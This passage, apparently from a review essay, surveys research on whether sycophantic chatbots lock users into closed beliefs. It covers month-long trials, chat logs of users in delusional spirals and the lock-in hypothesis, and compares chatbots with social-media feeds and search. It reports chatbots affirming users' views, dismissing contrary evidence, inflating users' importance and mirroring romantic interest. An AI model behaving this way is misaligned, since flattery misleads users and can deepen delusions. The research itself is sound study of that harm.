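In the earlier made-up cases, Ben stopped responding to Tom for one of three reasons: the chatbot replaced most of their conversations, his bound shrank, or his opinion drifted out of range. The three-week trial is most informative about the first reason. People became more inclined to take their problems to the chatbot and enjoyed their social lives a little less, which could eventually lead them to see less of their friends. But over the three weeks, participants with the sycophantic chatbot spent about as much time with others as those with the neutral one.

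Time together doesn't show what people talk about, though. A friend can keep Ruth's views close to other people's only if they discuss those views. The finding that people felt they had already talked a problem through suggests that a chatbot could replace such discussions even if friends still meet for lunch. To check, researchers could ask participants each week whether they had discussed that week's topics with anyone and whether that person had disagreed.

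The trial provides little evidence on the other two routes. It didn't measure the latitude of acceptance, and it covered personal problems, which often can't be placed on a scale that participants share with other people. The 0.20 gap between Ruth's and Tom's positions, for example, has no equivalent when the question is whether to end a particular friendship. The researchers also reset the chatbot's memory after every conversation, so the twelfth conversation was no better tailored to the user than the first. Participants still felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot.

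The neutral chatbot was less agreeable than an ordinary one because the researchers had removed the validation that GPT-4o would normally offer. The differences between a default chatbot and an especially sycophantic one would probably be smaller than those in the table.

In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot about a conflict made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Compared with a neutral chatbot, it did neither. This supports the suspicion that a good part of the large effects Cheng and colleagues found in quarrels came from the condemning chatbot. However, the two sets of outcomes aren't identical, since a person can feel more in the right without blaming anyone else more.

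### A month with a warmer chatbot

Ruth might get bored of a chatbot that agrees with her, and then its effect would fade. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how much the chatbot tried to build a relationship, for example by joking, showing interest in the user and claiming to have feelings. They did this with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity and could make stronger, weaker or negative.

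The same adjustment also raised the share of sycophantic answers on a standard test, from 37% at the researchers' coldest setting to 89% at their warmest. The trial used a somewhat narrower range, but its warm chatbots were probably both friendlier and more sycophantic than its cold ones.

People tired of the warm chatbots. They rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Their attachment didn't fade in the same way. Participants with warm chatbots felt sadder at the end of each week's conversations, by about 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. They also relied on the chatbot slightly more, by 2.7 points, where reliance meant acting on its advice or wishing they could talk to it between sessions. The researchers classified 23% of all participants as coming to like their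 chatbot less while wanting it more, so boredom may protect users less than one might hope.

The topic of conversation affected reliance more than warmth did. The researchers had half the participants discuss personal and emotional matters and the other half British policy. Reliance was 8.6 points higher in the personal conversations, and the gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Trials on personal advice, like that of Ibrahim and colleagues, may therefore overstate how much someone like Ruth would come to depend on a chatbot for her views on rents.

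Participants rated their support for a policy before and after each policy conversation. The chatbot always argued for the policy, so it agreed with supporters and opposed everyone else. An overall change in support would therefore measure persuasion, not the effect of a chatbot mirroring users' views. Comparing participants who initially favored the policy with those who initially opposed it would come closer to testing the effect of agreement, although the two groups also differ in other ways.

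One belief did change over the month. Participants who had used a warm chatbot were about 5 points out of 100 more inclined to believe that AI systems are actually conscious than those who had used a cold one. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single conversation with a warm or cold chatbot, and a month later the two groups showed no detectable difference in this belief. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people's beliefs about AI in general change only with repeated conversations.

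Timing could also explain the difference. The people who talked to the chatbot for a month answered the question at the end of their last session, while those who had one conversation answered it weeks later. A single conversation might have had the same effect, which then wore off. To tell whether the effect builds up with repeated use or fades after a conversation, researchers would have to ask some people right after their first conversation and others weeks after their twentieth. The belief is also unusual because the chatbot's own behavior could seem to be evidence for it. A chatbot that claims to have feelings gives its user a reason, if a bad one, to think that it has them, whereas the way it talks to Ruth isn't evidence about rents.

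### What memory adds

So far, there is little sign that chatbots with memory affect users much more strongly than chatbots without it. If they did, the memory reset in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues would matter a great deal. Kirk and colleagues gave half of their chatbots summaries of earlier conversations. Participants rated these chatbots' memory at 84 out of 100 and the others' at 33, but memory had no effect on how engaging they found the chatbot or on their well-being. They came to see a chatbot with memory as slightly more of a friend and less of a tool, though.

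In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of personalization on 992 people, who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about their life and personality, and the third group's received neither. Over the five days, all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more competent and useful, at about the same rate. A final task tested overreliance by counting how many impossible suggestions people accepted, and personalization made no difference there either.

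At first, people were less inclined to follow the personalized chatbots' advice, even on the first day, when the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember. The cause may have been its instructions to personalize its answers, which the third group's chatbot didn't have. The same doubt applied to the profiles in Jain and colleagues' audit.

After five days, participants in all groups were more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking a friend or an expert. Comfort with asking other people had also fallen since the start in the group without personalization and the group whose chatbot had conversation summaries. It held steady in the group whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a lot of information about its user seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend. Every group used a chatbot,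 so the fall could partly come from spending a week answering questions about one's relationships.

These results concern closeness and advice, but a chatbot's memory could affect a user's opinions without affecting either. A chatbot that remembers Ruth's view on rents can mirror that view from its first sentence, before she has said anything that week, whether or not she feels closer to the chatbot.

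### How long one conversation lasts

Effects can accumulate only if each one lasts until the next conversation, and there is good evidence that a single conversation can have lasting effects. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and 76% of those people reported two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice.

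In the comparison group, where participants talked to the chatbot about their hobbies, 60% also said they had followed its advice. Some of that advice was probably easy to follow, such as trying a new recipe, and some people may say they followed advice because it seems polite. The difference of 16 percentage points still suggests that a short conversation can affect what people do weeks later. When the chatbot had personal information about the participant, the share who followed its advice rose from 74% to 78%.

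Conversations with chatbots about politics can also have lasting effects. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, ran two trials with 811 and 838 Americans and found that a chatbot designed to bring people's views closer together reduced polarization, with effects still present after a month. The chatbot did about as well as a written text or a person paid to persuade. The lasting effect is consistent with the results of Costello and colleagues, whose chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months.

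Chatbots can also change how far away the other side seems. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats initially placed Republicans more than a standard deviation beyond their real position on environmentally friendly consumption, and so took the average Republican, who supported it, for an opponent. A ten-minute conversation with a chatbot that spoke for the other party corrected such beliefs. This matters for bounded confidence because Ruth can judge Tom's distance only from where she thinks he stands. If she places him at 0.40 when he is really at 0.50, he falls outside her bound of 0.25, and learning his actual position would bring him within it.

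In all of these studies, the chatbot told people something they hadn't already believed. The effect of agreement may fade sooner, since Ruth has little to remember from a conversation that repeated her own view. Or it may last longer, because nothing in her life contradicts that view afterwards. A proposed six-month field experiment, *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, could help settle this by following people's political attitudes while they use chatbots as they like. The proposal sets out the two competing predictions, that chatbots moderate their users or mirror them, and argues that neither has had an adequate test over a politically meaningful period.

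### Logs of people who spiraled

Chat logs can cover far longer use than any trial would allow. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analyzed the conversations of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. One of the 19 died by suicide. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. About half of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient.

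Chandra and colleagues built their model of the rational user to explain these cases, which come closer to a belief enclave than anything in the trials. They quote the standard psychiatric manual's definition of delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", which is also nearly the definition of an enclave with one member.

The researchers developed 28 codes for what a message might contain, and had a language model apply them to every message. Some codes apply to users, such as expressing a delusion or feeling isolated. Others apply to the chatbot, including six for sycophancy:

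- summarizing what the user said, to signal understanding
- affirming or encouraging the user's views
- dismissing evidence against them
- attributing great importance to the user or their ideas
- claiming that other people admire the user
- claiming to understand the user better than others do

The chatbot attributed great importance to the user or the ideas in 37.5% of its messages. At least one of the six codes applied to more than 70% of its messages, though the paper gives the figure as more than 80% elsewhere. Both figures include messages that were counted only because they summarized what the user had said, which a critical chatbot might also do before disagreeing. The model's coding matched the majority of the human coders in only 78% of a sample of 560 cases.

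The logs contain clear examples of mirroring. After a user expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, the chatbot became 7.4 times more likely to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. Moore and colleagues point out that such messages could prolong conversations or could come from people already deeply involved.

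This sample can't show how common spirals are. Calculating a rate requires the number of users who spiral and the total number of users, but the researchers looked for people who had been harmed and excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. They could have found nineteen such people whether the problem affected one user in ten thousand or one in ten million. The sample also can't show that sycophancy is more common in spirals than elsewhere, because that would require coding logs from ordinary users in the same way.

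The way people entered the sample also limits what the study can show about enclaves. Most came forward because they had concluded that a chatbot had harmed them, and many belonged to a support group for such people. They had come to doubt the beliefs they and the chatbot had agreed on, so those beliefs hadn't stayed closed. People who never came to doubt would have had no reason to volunteer, so the study may have missed the most durable enclaves. The logs also can't show how users responded when a relative or friend objected, unless they told the chatbot about it. Those responses would show whether a belief was still open to outside influence.

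Estimating how common sycophancy is requires conversations that weren't selected for bad outcomes, which chatbot companies have. Shen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, examined such conversations in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). According to Ibrahim and colleagues, this kind of analysis, covering tens of thousands of conversations, found that sycophancy was most common in advice about relationships and that users can push a chatbot into validating them. Some mirroring is therefore partly the user's doing. To learn whether the users in such conversations became less open to other views, a company would also have to measure their openness over time.

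### One shared belief instead of many

The research described so far in this section concerns individual users, but chatbots may also affect the beliefs of whole populations. Chatbots learn from what people write, people learn from chatbots, and developers then train new chatbots on what those people write. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop will eventually lead everyone to the same false beliefs, held so confidently that contrary evidence hardly matters. If they are right, researchers who look only for separate closed groups would miss the effect, because everyone would share the same beliefs.

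In the model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity. In every round, each person gets a new noisy measurement and sees the estimate of a single shared AI system, which combines everyone's estimates. People don't realize that the AI's estimate already contains their own, so they count their own evidence again each time they see it. The AI likewise counts its own earlier estimates again when it combines theirs.

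Whether this double counting gets out of hand depends on three numbers: how many users there are (n), how much weight the AI gives to each user's stated confidence (λ₁), and how much weight each user gives to the AI's (λ₂). Beliefs lock in on a false value if

n · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which borrowed confidence grows each time it passes from the users to the AI and back. With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, the factor is 1.21, so borrowed confidence grows by 21% per loop and is almost 14,000 times as large after 50 loops. Real evidence accumulates only at a steady pace, so it soon makes no difference, and people's early errors become permanent. If both weights are 0.09, the factor is 0.81, so borrowed confidence fades and everyone eventually finds the truth.

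The same formula can describe Ruth with a private chatbot. With one user, n is 1, so her beliefs lock in only if the two weights multiply to more than 1. That would never happen if she and the chatbot each trusted the other less than themselves. But a sycophantic chatbot has a very high λ₁. If it gave her stated confidence five times its normal weight, she would lock in if she gave the chatbot's confidence a weight above 0.2. Qiu and colleagues make a related point in words, that personalizing chatbots would replace one large echo chamber with a small one for each user. The lock-in hypothesis and the worry about one-person enclaves may describe the same process with different chatbots.

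In both versions, as in the Bayesian models of sycophancy, beliefs become fixed through excessive certainty rather than a confidence bound. The model also leaves out conversations between people. Tom could help her if he had evidence that hadn't passed through the chatbot, but he could make things worse if he had been using the same chatbot.

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the equations with a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The model played 100 people with opinions taken from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. It also played an authority that summarized all the opinions. The simulated people repeatedly consulted this authority and revised their views. On all four topics, their views converged near one end of the scale, at around 0.1 or 0.9.

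The simulated people unsurprisingly converged, since they all listened to one source. It is less clear why they moved to an extreme. Rodrigo's Oracle, which reports the average opinion, would have left them near the middle. The language model may have had its own leaning, or it may have overstated the majority view a little more each time it summarized. Language models told to trust an authority may also be much more compliant than people. The simulated people also encountered no new evidence, which the researchers want to add in future work.

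### Looking for lock-in in real conversations

To study actual users, Qiu and colleagues analyzed about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over a year in WildChat, the collection that Bisbee and colleagues used to study political wording. They extracted more than five million concepts from these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with broad subjects at the top and specific ideas at the ends. People's messages are diverse if two ideas taken at random from them tend to be far apart on the tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

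Over the year, the diversity of these concepts declined among people using GPT-4, as the hypothesis predicts, but rose among people using GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some users may have learned to use chatbots for a wider range of purposes, which would work against any loss of diversity.

The better evidence comes from the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. If chatbots retrained on recent human writing narrow people's ideas, diversity should start to fall faster after each switch. On the main measure, it did so after all three switches in the data. When the researchers looked at changes within individual heavy users, the results on all six measures were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues describe this as early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. For example, a new version might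 be better at certain tasks, and people might then use it mostly for those.

A more basic problem is that this method measures the diversity of concepts, not of opinions. It would find very little diversity if every user in the data argued about rent control, even with half for it and half against, and a lot if users who all held the same political views discussed twenty different subjects. The analysis can show that people's interests are converging, but not whether their opinions are.

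The same records could also be used to compare mirroring with lock-in, since the two predict different patterns. If chatbots mainly mirror their users, each person's messages should become more uniform over the months while people remain as different from one another as before. If chatbots mainly spread a common set of beliefs, the differences between people should shrink too. Testing this would require scoring the opinions in each message and separating the variation within each user's messages from the variation between users. Both could happen at once on different issues. A chatbot with no firm position on rents might repeat Ruth's view back to her, but teach her and Tom the same mistaken idea about something neither of them has thought about before.

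## How a chat differs from a ranked feed

Much of the worry about mirroring chatbots comes from an older worry about social media. Feed algorithms rank posts and videos mostly by predicting what each user will click on, like or watch. If people click on what they agree with, the feed should show them more of it, and critics have long suspected that this closes people off from other views. Researchers have since tested this in large experiments. How far the results apply to chatbots depends on how similar a chat is to a feed.

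### Selected and composed agreement

A feed can show Ruth only what other people have posted. Suppose she wants a rent cap that covers older buildings, exempts new ones and expires after ten years. Few posts will argue for exactly that, so her feed will fill up with posts for similar policies, such as a permanent cap. A chatbot can write a new argument for her exact position every Sunday.

Real feeds contain less agreement than people often assume. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) measured what American adults saw on Facebook in the summer of 2020. They counted a friend, page or group as like-minded if it was clearly on the user's political side. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. Only about one user in five got more than three quarters from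 like-minded sources.

Feeds can also run out of extreme material. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, analyzed transcripts of YouTube videos about gun control and the minimum wage. YouTube's recommendations after an extreme video were, on average, slightly more moderate. In Timoneda's audit, by contrast, two of the chatbots leaned further toward the user's views with each message.

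Endless agreement should strengthen an enclave, but a chatbot will also readily agree with a new view. Batista and Griffiths point out that a chatbot will probably say yes whether you ask if movies are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. If lunch with Tom moved Ruth to 0.60, her chatbot would probably agree with that too, while a feed trained on months of her clicks might keep showing her posts that suited her old view. Feeds may also adapt quickly, though. Liu and colleagues cite an audit in which YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting a user's extremist history once the user switched to moderate videos.

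A chatbot can also put an opposing argument in the same answer as a supporting one. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, 62% of the default chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning. Facebook users who later took part in an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues got about 72% of their posts from their own side, counting only posts from sources whose politics could be identified. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first counts arguments and the second counts posts, which may not be about politics. Still, an ordinary chatbot isn't obviously more one-sided than an ordinary feed.

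### Stated and inferred views

The algorithm that orders Ruth's feed has to infer what she likes from her behavior, and a click is ambiguous. She might open a landlord's post because it interests or annoys her. In a chat, she states her view on the issue under discussion, so the chatbot can mirror it more precisely.

In a working paper described by Fortune (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found that chatbots were less sycophantic when they turned a user's statement into a question. For example, "Rent caps protect tenants" would become "Do rent caps protect tenants?" Stating a view therefore probably strengthens mirroring in chats. But Ruth can leave her opinion out of her question, whereas she can't easily use a feed without leaving clicks behind. She has less control if the chatbot remembers what she said last month, since a stored profile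 makes some models more agreeable.

Precision may also affect what kind of group forms. A feed that has learned Ruth likes left-wing posts may show her posts of that kind about taxes, policing and schools as well as rents, which could draw her toward a whole political camp. A chatbot that repeats her view on rents gives her no reason to change her view on schools. If so, feeds should produce party-like groups more readily than chatbots do.

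### Company and privacy

A feed shows Ruth who wrote a post, how many people liked it and what people say about landlords in the comments. Seeing many people who share her view can make it seem more likely to be right. A private chat doesn't show her other people, and it lacks the mutual influence that holds groups together in bounded-confidence models, so it should be harder for a group to form.

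The privacy of a chat could help shield one user's beliefs from other people's objections. If Ruth posts on a feed that rent caps never slow down building, Tom can reply that they sometimes do, but if she types it to a chatbot, nobody else sees it and can object.

The evidence on this is indirect. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic chat made people feel less need to talk a problem through with a friend or relative (by 0.29 standard deviations), a larger drop than for a romantic partner. People's views probably also differ more from those of their friends and relatives than from their partner's. But the problems were personal, and the participants only predicted how a conversation would go. A more direct test would give people the same agreeable text about rents, either as a chatbot's private answer or as a post showing other people's reactions.

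### Asking questions and seeming neutral

Ruth can ask a chatbot for the best case against rent caps, then ask about any part of the answer she doubts. With a feed, she can only write to a post's author and hope for a reply. A chatbot can also correct her, as chatbots did in the experiments by Costello and colleagues and by Conlon and Schwardmann. These differences should weaken enclaves if users ask such questions or the chatbot raises objections unprompted.

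A chatbot's apparent neutrality has both benefits and risks. A post by a tenants' union has the union's name on it, so Ruth knows to discount it a little. A chatbot has no obvious stake in rents, and Rathje and colleagues found that people see agreeable chatbots as unbiased. If Ruth mistakes the chatbot's agreement for an impartial expert's judgment, it will add more to her certainty than another post from the union would. In Martins's model, this mistake narrows the range of opinions a person responds to.

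Seeming neutral could also help a chatbot that disagrees with its user. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked to chatbots that took either their side of an issue or the opposite side. Most could tell which side their chatbot was on, but they were less accurate when it disagreed with them, particularly when it was presented as a member of their own political group. The researchers suggest that its respectful tone may have made the disagreement less obvious. People who don't notice the disagreement have less reason to dismiss the chatbot's view, but they may also leave believing that it agreed with them.

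A chatbot's tone probably determines how much of this advantage it keeps. People saw the disagreeable chatbots in Rathje and colleagues' experiments as highly biased, so a chatbot that challenges political views too openly seems to lose its neutral image.

### Experiments that changed what people saw

The largest experiments on feeds took place during the 2020 US election, in a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Nyhan and colleagues ran one of them with 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, they moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups further down the feeds of a randomly chosen half. The share of posts these users saw from like-minded sources fell to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the other half.

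The change had no measurable effect on any of the eight main outcomes, which included how extreme people's politics were, how they felt about the other party and whether they believed false claims. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. They also looked for effects within groups, such as people with strong political views or very one-sided feeds, and none of the 272 estimates was statistically significant.

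Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary by IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes didn't change. According to the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, attitudes also didn't change in another of the project's experiments, which reduced the number of reshared posts.

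A similar experiment on X did change opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) reports nearly 5,000 participants. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative in their political priorities and in their views on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Those who switched the other way showed no comparable change.

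Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people followed explain this. The ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the researchers switched the algorithm off. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, notes that people's opinions on current issues changed but their party identification did not.

This is strong evidence that a feed can influence opinions. On average, though, the feed made people more conservative, which is closer to persuasion than to mirroring. A feed that mirrored its users' views should have made liberals more liberal and conservatives more conservative.

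### Slanted videos and hostile posts

Liu and colleagues tested the filter bubble idea more directly by building a website that looked like YouTube and filling it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Each participant watched a first video, then chose each next one from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. In the slanted version, three of the four recommendations were on the same side as the video just watched, compared with two in the balanced version. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

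The recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with the balanced version, the slanted version raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. But their opinions hardly changed. In most comparisons across the three experiments with this design, the researchers found no significant effect. The two exceptions were in one experiment on the minimum wage, where the slanted version made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates whose first video was conservative moved by 0.05.

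The opinion shift among conservatives is about as large as the shift an affirming chatbot produced in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, if each point in those experiments is a hundredth of the scale. But the chatbot effect was measured against a conversation about pets and the video effect against balanced recommendations, so their similar sizes don't show that the two are equally powerful.

A fourth experiment, with 1,032 people, tested the "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become more extreme over time. Some participants watched a series of videos about the minimum wage that grew more extreme, while others watched a series that stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity made no difference. The side the videos took did influence moderates, so the experiment could detect persuasion.

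In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the tone of people's feeds instead of their political slant. They recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which scored political posts for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. A post counted as hostile if it contained at least four of the eight. After a three-day baseline, the extension spent a week moving hostile posts down in some people's feeds and adding more of them to other people's.

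On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues point out that Americans' feelings typically change by about that much over three years. Three quarters of the participants hadn't noticed any effect of the extension, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

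Feelings toward a party differ from all four outcomes that matter here. Ruth could come to dislike landlords without changing her view of rent caps or becoming any surer of it. She might then listen to landlords less, but the experiment didn't test that. Takács and colleagues also found that disliking someone slightly more made little difference to that person's influence.

### What carries over to chatbots

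In these experiments, making Facebook feeds much less one-sided changed nothing the researchers could measure, though many people had assumed that one-sided feeds were dividing the country. Showing that people see one-sided content is therefore not enough to show that it affects them. The same caution applies to audits that find a lot of mirroring in chatbots.

However, the results don't show that mirroring chatbots are harmless. One reason is that political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw. The average participant saw 143 posts a day from like-minded sources with the ordinary feed and 92 with the altered one. If about 7% of the missing 51 posts were political, the experiment removed only three or four political posts a day. By contrast, when Ruth talks to her chatbot about rents, all of its replies are on that subject.

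Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment allows a rough comparison with Facebook. Their more sycophantic chatbot raised the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77%, which moved the average person's decision about 0.09 standard deviations further toward their initial leaning. On Facebook, the share of politically identifiable posts from people's own side fell by a similar amount, from about 72% to 56%, but seven of the eight outcomes changed by 0.03 standard deviations or less. The same amount of slant may matter more in a conversation, where all of it bears on one question. The timing also differed, since people decided right after the chat, whereas the Facebook surveys covered politics in general over several weeks.

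Another reason for caution is that most participants had been using Facebook for years. If the feed had already affected them, three months of a different one might not undo it. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that reducing like-minded content may have a smaller effect than increasing it would. The experiment on X supports the second point, since turning the algorithm on changed opinions and turning it off didn't change them back. Similarly, if a company made its chatbot less agreeable after several years and its users' opinions stayed the same, we couldn't conclude that the earlier version had never influenced them.

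The lasting effect on X came from the accounts people had followed. A chatbot's nearest equivalents are the news sources and books it recommends. In the audit by Bisbee and colleagues, these recommendations differed greatly between liberal and conservative users. If Ruth subscribes to a newsletter because her chatbot suggested it, the newsletter will keep arriving even if she stops using the chatbot.

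The experiment on hostile posts applies less well to chatbots. A chatbot can agree with Ruth about rents without insulting landlords, and the chatbots in most of these studies were polite. In the additional experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person in a conflict more than a neutral one did. Chatbots might therefore leave people with less animosity than feeds do, even if people get the same amount of agreement from both.

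None of the feed experiments measured the range of opinions that could still influence people, so there are no results on openness to apply to chatbots.

### Chat compared with search

Chatbots are in some ways more like search engines than feeds, because people use them by asking for something. In an early direct test, *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Nikhil Sharma, Q. Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao had people research a disputed political issue with either a conventional search engine or a conversational one based on a language model. Those who used the conversational one asked more questions that favored their existing view. This bias grew when the researchers gave the system an opinion that matched the user's.

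One plausible explanation is that people type keywords into a search engine but write whole sentences to a chatbot. The search "rent control effects" doesn't favor either side, but the question "Why do rent caps help tenants?" assumes that they do. If the AI Security Institute's result applies here, that question will also get a more agreeable answer than a neutral one would.

But search engines can have the same problem. Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky, in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (2025), ran 21 studies on platforms that included Google and ChatGPT. People's beliefs shaped their search terms, and the narrow results limited how much they changed their minds. Broader results led them to change their minds more. So a chatbot that answered a broader question than Ruth asked could make her more open to other views than a search engine that searched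 only for what she typed.

Later experiments have found little difference in what people learn. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Lennart Luettgau, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran trials with 2,858 people in the UK, who researched political issues either with a chatbot or by searching the internet. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to about the same extent. Similarly, in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, people who debated a chatbot changed their opinions no more than those who read an opposing statement and could search the web.

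These results don't contradict the one from 2024. People may ask a chatbot slanted questions and still learn the main facts from its answers, especially if it gives both sides. But the trials by Luettgau and colleagues measured knowledge, not openness. Two people can know the same facts about rent caps but differ in how ready they are to hear what follows from them. To compare how chat and search affect openness, researchers would have to add the follow-up test that the chatbot experiments also lack.

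### Whether people choose agreement

If people preferred chatbots that challenged them, companies would have a reason to build them, and mirroring might disappear without anyone intervening. But companies would have a reason to increase mirroring if people preferred chatbots that agreed with them.

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people each describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. The chatbots were unlabeled and came in random order. Participants then picked the one they would most like to continue talking to, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. Because that is a majority, most participants would also have picked it over either of the others alone, provided those who chose it the first time did so again.

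People who picked the sycophantic chatbot did so more for comfort than for quality. Compared with people who picked the challenging one, they were more likely to say that their chatbot understood them best, and they found it easier to talk to, but they were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to praise its objectivity. So people may know that they give something up by picking the sycophantic chatbot, which 45.4% chose not to do.

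Rathje and colleagues also found that people preferred agreeable chatbots to ones that challenged their political views, and chose to interact with the agreeable ones. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts had the same preference.

Conlon and Schwardmann instead found a slight preference for the less sycophantic chatbot. After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was from 1 to 5. The more sycophantic chatbot scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. Participants also chose whether to have the same chatbot or a different one for a later task, knowing that the choice would be carried out for a few of them. About 65% wanted the same one. That share was 1.5 percentage points lower with the more sycophantic chatbot,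 a difference that could be due to chance.

The choices on offer were quite different:

| Experiment | Agreeable chatbot | Alternative | Subject | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic | Neutral or challenging | Personal problems | Sycophantic, by 54.6% |
| Rathje and colleagues | Affirming | Challenging | Political issues | Affirming |
| Cheng and colleagues | Approving | Condemning | Personal conflicts | Approving |
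| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic | Default, already sycophantic | Decisions, mostly with money at stake | Default, slightly |

Only Conlon and Schwardmann asked whether people want more agreement than an ordinary chatbot already gives. In the other experiments, the alternative to the sycophantic chatbot was less agreeable than the chatbots most people use. Even the neutral chatbot in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues was unusually cool in tone, because its validating language had been removed. Someone who wanted an ordinary, friendly chatbot may have picked the sycophantic one because it was the closest option.

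All four results would make sense if people like agreement up to a point and then start to find it tiresome or unhelpful. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that today's chatbots may already be near that point. If they are right, companies have little to gain from making chatbots either more or less sycophantic.

The subject of the conversation may explain part of the difference too. Someone working out a tax bill wants the right answer, and reassurance gets in the way. Someone who has fallen out with a friend may mainly want to feel understood. In a political conversation, the user may want either, depending on whether they are trying to decide how to vote or just complaining about their rent.

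Brief tests may also be a poor guide to what people want in the long run. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, the appeal of warm chatbots faded over the month. Other qualities can matter more than agreement. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised the share of participants who wanted the same chatbot again by about 5.6 percentage points, nearly four times as much as extra sycophancy lowered it.

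Most people also seem to prefer agreement without avoiding disagreement. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people picked videos from their own side only 4 to 5 percentage points more often than if they had chosen at random. On Facebook, people whose feeds contained fewer like-minded posts became more likely to react to the ones they saw, but they spent about as much time on the platform as before.

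A minority of users do insist on agreement. If agreement also affects them most, an experiment that assigns chatbots at random will understate the harm to them, because it averages their results with everyone else's. Liu and colleagues describe how researchers have dealt with this problem for partisan television news, whose effects depend on what viewers would have chosen to watch. Researchers could ask people which kind of chatbot they prefer, assign them one at random anyway, and compare the effects on those who wanted agreement with the effects on those who didn't.

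Conlon and Schwardmann looked at a related choice, which is whether people want to discuss a decision with a chatbot at all. Before each decision, participants said whether they would rather chat about it or save the chat for a later one. They asked for chats more often when a task was complex or had a correct answer, and less often when it raised a moral question. They were no more likely to ask for a chat on the tasks where chatting pushed people's decisions further apart.
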